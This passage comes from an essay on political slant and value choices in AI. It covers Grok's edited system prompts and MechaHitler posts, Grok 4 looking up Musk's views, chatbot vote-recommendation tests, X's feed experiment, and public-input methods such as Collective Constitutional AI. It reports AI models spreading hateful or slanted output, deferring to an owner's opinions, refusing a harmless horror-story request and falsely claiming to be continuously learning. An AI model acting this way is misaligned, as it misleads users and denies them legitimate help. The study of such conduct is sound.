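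Something similar happened in May, when an employee, again acting alone by xAI's account, added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt. Grok repeated the theme in public until xAI disabled the passage. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that Musk, who comes from South Africa, often shares claims of violence and discrimination against white people there. The passage therefore matched the owner's opinions, which is suggestive but doesn't show who asked for it.

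The July 2025 changes to Grok were different because xAI made them as a company and Musk had promised something like them. In June, after a user complained that Grok was too progressive about political violence, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and said he would fix it. Early in July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims. On July 11 it issued a new prompt that told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers.

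The New York Times tested the effect of these edits. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. This comes close to isolating the prompt's effect, and it was possible only because the old prompts were public.

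According to a Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Retellings often leave out the shift to the left. The mixed result suggests that a few sentences of prompt can quickly shift a model's politics without giving its owner the politics he asked for.

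Two of Grok's answers show how a chatbot can be slanted without saying anything obviously false. Grok had annoyed Musk's followers by answering that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. When asked in the Times test which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May 16 prompt declined to say, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. This answer was about the number of incidents, while the one that annoyed Musk's followers was about deaths, so the two do not necessarily contradict each other.

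The Times also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public version's slant. The comparison is good evidence that the prompt caused the slant. The best evidence that the choices were deliberate comes instead from the wording of the prompts and Musk's promise of a fix. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote during these events that it was unclear whether Musk was personally driving the changes.

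### Why Grok 4 looked up its owner

In the same month, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and users saw that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard documented this first. When he asked Grok about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. TechCrunch got similar results on other controversial subjects. Grok did not look up Musk's views on harmless subjects, such as the best type of mango.

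In *Grok*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, doubted the obvious explanation that Grok had another hidden instruction. He paid for an account and asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported. The model's written reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel". When Willison asked for its system prompt, Grok readily repeated it. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions.

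Willison inferred that Grok turned to Musk's views without being instructed to. The prompt identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and the model had learned in training that Musk owned xAI. In his account, a question addressed to "you" called for an opinion, and Grok, having none of its own, used its owner's. When Willison asked instead whom "one" should support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit, ran several searches and produced a table of arguments for each side. When another user ran the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

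These are only a handful of runs, and a prompt recited by a chatbot can't rule out a cause in the model's training. Still, the change of wording fits Willison's account better than a standing order to follow Musk. On July 15 xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinion but that, as a product of xAI, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI has an interest in this version, since it clears the company of giving such an order. But *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) records that the company also conceded the behaviour was wrong, in a developer's note in the prompt that called it undesirable for a "truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. In the meantime xAI added a line telling Grok to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated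 beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If Willison is right, this slant resulted from neglect, and it shows a weakness in trying to prevent slant by publishing prompts. A reviewer who read every line of Grok 4's instructions would have approved them. The slant appeared only when somebody asked the right kind of question and looked at where the model searched.

### Grok in 2026

xAI's later edits pulled Grok back closer to neutrality, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*. The Washington Post tested several chatbots in 2026 and found Grok further to the right than the others, though it still gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports. The same was often true of Arya, a chatbot marketed around Christian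 and conservative values. An owner's politics, or a product's advertising, is evidently a poor guide to what a model will say.

A test in October 2026 gave a much starker picture. A research group called Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. It put each question three times, through the API with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Do AIs have party leanings too?"), a Taiwanese news report that worked from Convovo's published data, gives the counts:

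| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Party chosen most often | Democratic, 1,082 | Republican, 952 |
| Share of those naming a major-party candidate | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

The two percentages people quote, 97 and 92, leave out refusals. The question's wording also ruled out the cautious answer that most chatbots would otherwise give, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the question. OpenAI said that an API test does not reflect the experience of using ChatGPT. That is a fair point about ordinary users, but a newspaper or public body that builds its own service on one of these models will usually use the API, and would get the model that Convovo tested.

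Neither figure shows that anyone instructed the models to favor a party. OpenAI's model leaned further toward one party than Grok did, and if that isn't proof of an instruction, Grok's result isn't either. Search results may strongly affect a model's choices. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. But because Convovo made both changes at once, the test can't show which one made Grok refuse.

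Convovo also found that every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (the word fragments that models read) that the researchers had not written and could neither see nor remove. These tokens might be harmless instructions for using the search tool, but outsiders cannot read them to check. Users caught the line about Musk and Trump in 2025 because they could read the prompt.

Meanwhile, Grok moved into government. In July 2025, the same week xAI was explaining the MechaHitler incident, the Pentagon named xAI as one of four companies, with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, that would help develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On August 31, 2026, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join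 Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The platform serves about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

A claim about Grok's use by the general public is less well supported. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) calls Grok the engine behind a new federal website, but its only source is a post Musk shared saying that Grok is "helping" to power the site.

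The Pentagon's staff get special versions of these products, so we can't infer from tests of the consumer chatbot and the API whether those versions are slanted, or in which direction. Staff can also choose among three companies' models, so they can avoid Grok more easily than someone could avoid a benefits office's only chatbot. A citizen using a government website probably wouldn't have that choice or know which model was answering.

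### The experiment on X's feed

The evidence above concerns what systems produce. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured how a system affected its users, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 participants completed the final survey.

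People who choose an algorithmic feed may differ from those who avoid it, but the study assigned feeds at random, so later differences between the groups should come from the feed. The researchers separately analysed people who had been using the chronological feed before the study, for whom the treatment was switching the algorithm on, and people who had been using the algorithmic feed, for whom it was switching the algorithm off.

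Switching it on moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome among people who had used the chronological feed | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
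|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Participants did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans, and they did not come to dislike the other party more. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, calls the changes small but meaningful, which seems fair for seven weeks of using a free app. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is less precise than the size of the study suggests, because it comes only from the 1,200 or so of the 4,965 participants who started on the chronological feed. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed,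 but the sample is too small to be sure.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in the chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones, but the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The slant is in what the algorithm added to the feeds people had built for themselves. The biggest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

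Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's politics. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Users who had the algorithm switched on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed because it shows posts from everyone a user follows. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would contain about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

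This also helps explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on their political attitudes. That experiment only switched algorithms off, and on X, switching them off had no effect either. The Meta result therefore leaves open whether its algorithms ever influenced anyone. Nobody has tested switching the algorithms on for Meta users with chronological feeds, and the findings from X may not apply to Meta's platforms, which differ in content and ownership.

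One weakness in the explanation is that about three-quarters of participants had started with the default feed, while the others had deliberately chosen the chronological one. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but people who want control over their feed may also react differently to losing it, which could explain part of the contrast between switching on and switching off.

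The experiment shows an effect but not intent. Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when it began, and would not publicly endorse Trump for another year. More importantly, an earlier study found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. A formula that ranks posts by engagement could produce the same pattern without any political intent if conservative activists wrote the posts that people respond to. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Determining whether the slant was deliberate would require X's internal records of why its engineers chose the ranking weights, which EU platform law may help regulators obtain.

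### A state's values in a model

Governments can also try to slant chatbots, and China's does so openly. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power. It is less clear how closely the models' output follows these rules.

The rules show what the government wants, but not how any model answers. A model could comply by refusing a question, which at least lets the user know that something is missing, or by giving a short, fluent answer that leaves out the central fact.

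Training text could produce a similar slant without any decision by the developer, because the state also censors the Chinese-language internet. A model slanted this way would probably be more evasive in Chinese than in English. Avoiding a subject equally in both languages would suggest choices the developer made later, in tuning or filters.

Such a slant has a legal basis inside China, which bears on the authority condition of the working test for value capture. But the law does little to show that the public authorised the choice, because citizens can't vote out the people who wrote it or campaign freely against it. For a user in Kenya or Brazil, Chinese law confers no authority at all. Refusals learned in tuning can remain when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. A city that built an information service on such a model might end up applying another state's censorship without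 anybody in the city having decided to.

### Intent, effect and harm

| Case | Evidence of intent | Evidence of effect | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for chatbots | Strong: the law sets the aim | None from the law alone | None from the law alone |
| Grok's prompts of July 2025 | Fairly strong: published wording and Musk's promise | Strong, on answers | Hateful posts in public; otherwise unmeasured |
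| Grok's prompts of February and May 2025 | Strong for an employee, weak for the company | Fair: xAI admitted both | Brief and unmeasured |
| Grok 4 consulting Musk's posts | Weak | Strong on sources, mixed on answers | Unmeasured |
| Candidate choices by Grok and GPT, October 2026 | Weak | Strong, but only for forced answers | Unmeasured |
| X's feed in 2023 | Weak | Strong, on people's opinions | Open to argument |

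Evidence of intent is strongest where somebody wrote the aim down and outsiders could read it. This makes the ranking a little unfair, because xAI looks worse than it would have if it had kept its prompts secret. A company that builds in a slant through its choice of raters may leave no evidence of intent, so finding none is only weak evidence that the slant was unintended.

Harm is hard to establish even on X. Newspapers and campaigners shift people's opinions all the time, and a shift toward conservative views is no worse in itself than a shift toward liberal ones. The stronger objection is that the algorithm more than halved the share of news reports in people's feeds, and they had no practical way of noticing. Users could switch to the chronological feed, which was one tab away. But for people in the experiment who had been using the algorithm, switching for seven weeks made no measurable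 difference to their opinions or the accounts they followed.

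## Asking the public what a system should do

The people a public AI system sorts or advises ought to have a say in some of its value choices, such as what a risk score predicts or what a chatbot tells people about appeals. In *participatory specification*, affected people help decide what a system should do. A fair process can give a value choice some of the authority it would lack under value capture. But whoever runs the process decides whom to invite, what to ask and how to combine the answers, so an operator that wants a particular result can often get it without altering any answers.

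### Eight steps

Suppose the city with the benefits chatbot wants residents to help decide what it tells people after a refusal.

1. Define the public. Claimants, people who may need to claim one day and taxpayers all have a stake, but bad advice costs claimants the most. The city has to decide how many places each group gets.
2. Recruit. An open web form attracts people with spare time and strong opinions. Drawing names at random from claim files reaches people who would never volunteer, though many will come only if the city pays them and provides interpreters or childcare.
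3. Inform. Participants can't judge the chatbot without knowing how often refusals turn out to be wrong and what an appeal costs. If the city writes the briefing alone it can tilt the result, so a tenants' association or legal aid office should get equal space.
4. Elicit. The city can ask for general principles, or show people two replies to the same resident and ask which is better.
5. Combine. It can count votes, require support from every group, or have participants negotiate a text.
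6. Translate into rules. "Be open about people's rights" is too vague to test. A vendor can build, and an outsider can check, "every answer about a refusal gives the appeal deadline and links to the form".
7. Check the system. Somebody sends the chatbot a few hundred questions and counts how often it follows the rule. Participants should read some of the replies too, because a rule can produce answers that none of its supporters had in mind.
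8. Report back. The city publishes what participants asked for, what it did, and why it refused the rest.

### Four ways of asking

A survey is the cheapest way to reach a representative sample. The organiser sets the questions in advance, and people spend about a minute on each. This works well enough for asking whether they would rather get a decision by letter or by phone, but poorly for choosing a threshold for fraud checks, because few people have ever thought about one.

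On Polis, an open-source online voting platform that governments have used, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They can also add their own for others to vote on, which turns up ideas the organiser missed. Participants don't discuss the statements with each other, though, so nobody has to answer an objection.

A third method has each participant build a small model that votes on their behalf. The standard example is WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and must choose which organisation receives each delivery. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, time since the last delivery and other factors. A program used each person's answers to learn a model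 that scored recipients. For every new delivery, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher it comes in each ranking. The method suits decisions that recur thousands of times. The organiser still picks the factors, and somebody has to decide how much each group's models count. In WeBuildAI, the participants gave the charity's staff the largest share of the vote.

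A citizens' jury is slower and more expensive than a survey. A dozen or two people, chosen to resemble the population, spend several days hearing and questioning witnesses and debating the issue before they make recommendations. In 2019 Britain's data-protection regulator and a group of health researchers ran two juries of 18 people on whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. The jurors mostly put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, and gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice. If a survey had asked only whether AI should explain its decisions, most people would probably have said yes in every case.

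| Method | Who writes the questions | Do participants hear counter-arguments? | Use in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Organiser | Rarely | Simple preferences, such as letter or phone |
| Voting on statements | Organiser, then participants | Only as rival statements | Finding problems the office has missed |
| Personal voting models | Organiser picks the factors | Rarely | Repeated choices, such as whose home to inspect first |
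| Citizens' jury | Organiser sets the topic, jurors question witnesses | Yes, for days | Thresholds and other trade-offs |

An office that can afford two methods could use statement voting to find out what people care about, then give the most divisive statements to a jury.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that, to their knowledge, the result was the first language model tuned on principles collected from the public.

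The project used Constitutional AI, a training method in which the developer writes a list of principles and a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle from the list. Training then pushes the chatbot toward the preferred answers. Since the principles are in ordinary English, people with no technical knowledge can write them.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI by requiring participants to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had drawn a lot of spam, and trying other ways to teach participants about the subject had not solved the problem.

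The filter was reasonable for an experiment, but it excluded a large part of the public. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, and fewer will have both read about and discussed such systems. A benefits office that used a similar filter would exclude many of the claimants who most need its chatbot to be clear. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time for deliberation in communities with little experience of AI.

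The voting page opened with 21 seed statements, which the researchers had written to show participants what a usable statement looked like. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, sometimes rewriting a clumsy one instead of deleting it, which left 275. These received at most about 140 votes each on average, so each score reflects the views of relatively few people.

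A real objection here is that the organiser controls the questions. Seven of the seed statements came from the constitution that Anthropic had already written for Claude. The moderators also deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, since a change to the constitution could not give the model any means of reporting. That was technically correct, but it meant that they judged the relevance of the public's wishes by what the training method could achieve. A public body running such an exercise should pass demands that the technology can't meet to somebody who can consider them, because a demand like "a person should answer the phone" may be the most useful thing residents say.

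The best reply is that participants added things the researchers had not thought of. No seed statement mentioned disability, but participants wrote several that did, and these became a principle favouring answers that are "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's own constitution had nothing as specific on disability.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis placed the participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, with people who voted alike close together, and a clustering program then divided them into two opinion groups. To choose statements for the constitution, the researchers used a measure called *group-aware consensus*. It multiplies the probabilities that a random member of each group agrees:

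score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B) × …

The score runs from 0, when at least one group has no members who agree, to 1, when every member of every group agrees. Passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing. The score is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the city's residents have never had a claim refused and the other 20 per cent have. The figures below are invented.

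| Statement about the chatbot | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should advise people to reapply before appealing | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.285 |
| It should offer to file the appeal | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.285 |
| It should always give the appeal deadline | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.740 |

In the top row, overall support is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, enough to win a referendum. The score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, because most people who have had a refusal don't want this advice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI amounts to a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern. That oversimplifies the scoring, since a rule with 82 per cent support can fail, but people who voted against a successful principle still have to live with it.

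The row about filing the appeal shows a more serious weakness. It gets the same score even though the groups have swapped positions. The measure lets the small group block what it dislikes but not obtain what it needs. If the current arrangement serves a minority badly, blocking changes keeps that arrangement in place.

Majorities sometimes vote for what a minority needs, as they did for the disability principle, but the measure protects only groups that the clustering program finds, and the program groups people by their votes alone. If blind residents are 1 per cent of each opinion group, their unanimous opposition hardly changes the score. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, both for privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. A city would do better to publish separate results for the people most affected, in groups large enough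 to protect their identity, and to send any statement with strong support in one group to a jury even if its overall score is low.

The cut-off also involved a judgement. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups that agree equally, a statement needs just over 85 per cent support in each to pass. The researchers matched the length because they knew the training worked with a document of that size and because it made the models easier to compare. But this meant that the length of a company's document determined how many of the public's statements were included. Another organiser cannot simply reuse the same cut-off, because the score depends on the number of groups. If 90 per cent of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups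 and 0.59 with five.

The average score across all statements was 0.64 and the median was 0.70, which Huang and colleagues take as a hopeful sign that public participation could cross partisan lines. As in the survey Nelson describes, people agreed partly because the statements were so general. Two seed statements did pose a real political choice. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither drew enough consensus to be included, so the public constitution takes no position on that choice, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles. A benefits system can't leave such choices open, because it will have some threshold for fraud checks whether or not residents agree on one.

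Consensus is also the wrong test for rights. Suppose the city asks whether the chatbot should help every claimant to appeal, including recent immigrants, and most people in a group that makes up a third of residents say no. The statement fails, even though the law may require that help. A group that can block oppressive rules can also block protective ones. The usual solution is to exclude legal rights from the vote and tell participants so at the start, which I think is enough for public bodies.

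### How the resulting model behaved

The researchers turned the remaining statements into training principles by manually merging similar ones and rewording each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the public list had 75 principles, the company's own had 58, and the two shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's list emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

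The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The two scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found them equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless, a margin at which it would win about 53 of 100 comparisons. Another test measured whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, and CIP called this a success.

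However, the experiment compared two documents, so it is weak evidence about the procedures that produced them. Anthropic's staff could have written a list with the same emphasis on impartiality and perhaps got the same lower bias. The results show that public input need not make a model worse, but the case for asking the public still has to rest mainly on the public's authority to decide what the system should do.

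The researchers compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The public model matched every group less well than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer polls the way they do. Comparing a public system's opinions with the population's may therefore be the wrong way to check it.

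The public constitution improved some replies and changed others in ways participants may not have intended. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. But when asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the standard model wrote one. The public constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary", but the people who agreed with this probably didn't want to stop adults from reading horror stories. The public model also told a user that it was continuously learning, which fit a principle about learning from mistakes but conflicted with others on the same list that required accuracy.

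Showing participants such replies before finalising the rules would have caught some of these problems, and Huang and colleagues suggest giving people examples of model behaviour in future. They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

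OpenAI asked people to judge particular answers instead of principles. Its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, is a long public document that few people would read in full. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their ranking. They could write in their own language but had to be able to read English.

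To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. It measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, so some of the agreement may come from the model's general sense of what people like. It would help to know how well a ranking model does without the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that when the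 answers on offer are too alike, people's choices can't show how their values differ. OpenAI tried to avoid this by generating three answers that reflected different realistic opinions, but people could still rank only those answers.

Averages also hide disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), people who rated the same answer on a five-point scale differed in 85.3 per cent of cases. That figure includes trivial differences, such as a 4 against a 5, so it doesn't show that most of the disagreements were deep. But whoever reduces the ratings to one number is usually overruling somebody. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

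OpenAI then turned the gaps into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by a model, and reviewed them internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the outcome on the most contested subjects. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any political subject. Another vendor, OwnYourAI, reproduces the wording, which keeps an existing ban on exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Participants had also supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people and allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither change, and put off the one on erotica pending more research and product work.

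Critics of corporate participation would expect this pattern. The change to political content clarified a rule OpenAI already had, and the company made no change where the public wanted something different. OpenAI had also warned that it was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority.

Still, OpenAI had a good reason for refusing tailored political content. Each participant judged a reply to one person and did not have to consider what happens when a campaign generates a million such messages, each fitted to its reader. Participants might have ranked the answers differently if they had heard that argument, and OpenAI could have gone back and asked them. It concedes that it never checked its final proposals with participants, that they judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another, and that such a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough.

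*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026), dealt with part of this by collecting the criteria behind people's rankings of contested answers, so that an outsider can see why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores built from these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had held back for testing. The reasons may be more useful to a public body than the rankings, because officials can respond to the reasons people give.

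### What today's specifications rest on

These exercises have had a small influence on the documents that govern the main chatbots. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from Collective Constitutional AI, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced that list of principles with a constitution written by its own staff. They took comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but a representative sample of the public had no comparable role.

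In February 2025, OpenAI said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had led to some changes in its Model Spec, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the things that prompt revisions, alongside internal findings, policy changes and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change. People outside it can comment, but they have no vote on the final text, which a group of staff from different departments approves.

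The same account says the Spec has three goals, which are to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". The last goal partly serves the company's own interests, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it where people can argue with it. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity, which gives outsiders a clear standard for judging its conduct.

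In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the announcement, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and will keep improving it based on research, use and feedback. The summary mentions no new survey or vote behind the five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that few people would disagree with any of the five, that they often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The public constitution of 2023 had much the same problem.

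Methods for checking whether a model follows its specification have improved more than methods for giving the public a say in writing it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios that measure how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. A city could write similar tests for its own rules, and it would need to, because a developer's specification leaves a great deal to the operator. Under the Model Spec, organisations that build on OpenAI's models can override many defaults and explicitly tell a model to argue from a particular perspective. Even if everyone had voted on the Spec, a city could still write a system prompt that steers residents away from appeals, unless some other rule stopped it. Residents therefore need a say in the city's own instructions.

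### When participation is a token

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, described participation as a ladder of eight rungs. She classed consultation as tokenism when the people consulted had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises recent projects that collect people's preferences to tune language models for giving stakeholders input but no power over the final model.

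OpenAI's survey fits that description, since the company could refuse anything. Collective Constitutional AI is more complicated. Its participants had considerable power within the experiment, because statements that passed moderation and the cut-off went into training without further policy review. But the experiment trained a research model, while Claude's users went on talking to a model that followed Anthropic's list.

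Token participation can be worse than none. An operator that has held a consultation can tell critics that the public has had a say, and the residents who gave their time may not come to the next one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger, writing that their method does not cover how a company is run and could distract from work on that.

There are two good replies to the objection that the operator can still reject what the public asks for. First, consultation leaves a public record if the organiser publishes the results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects both released their data, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did, and the operator has to explain a refusal. Second, an accountable body can't give up every veto. A council that had promised to adopt whatever residents voted for might have to break discrimination law or spend money it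 doesn't have. Residents who didn't take part in the consultation also elected the council.

A city needs a veto over the public's proposals, but it should limit that veto before it knows what they are. It can announce which choices are open and which the law has already settled. It can promise to adopt every proposal that meets a stated standard, or to have a named official refuse it in writing within, say, 60 days. Someone outside the department that runs the chatbot should choose the facilitator and approve the briefing. Participants should see the chatbot's final instructions and a sample of its replies, and be able to publish a dissent if the city has changed the meaning of their proposals.

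The city should also let participants recommend not building the system. Most exercises start after the decision to build, when participants can discuss only how the system should behave. Amsterdam piloted a model for screening welfare applications even though its council of welfare clients had objected.

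## Putting public values into a purchase

Most public bodies buy their AI instead of building it, so what residents or councillors decide about a system has no effect until it is written into a contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 city employees who handle technology or purchasing in seven US cities. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves. They buy it under the same rules as pencils and school buses. Those rules are meant to ensure a good price and honest bidding, and a system can satisfy all of them even if the vendor made the most important value choices in its design.

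### Buying as policymaking

When a US agency wants to change how it treats people, it usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Federal law exempts contracts and internal management from the comment procedure. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that this exemption has become a serious gap, because an agency can now adopt a policy by buying software that contains it. Nobody has to propose the policy, explain it or keep a record of the alternatives. Purchasing law has its own safeguards, but generally only a losing bidder can use them. A claimant can't challenge a purchase on the ground that the software uses the wrong threshold. If the system keeps learning from new data, its policy can also change after the purchase without anyone deciding to change it.

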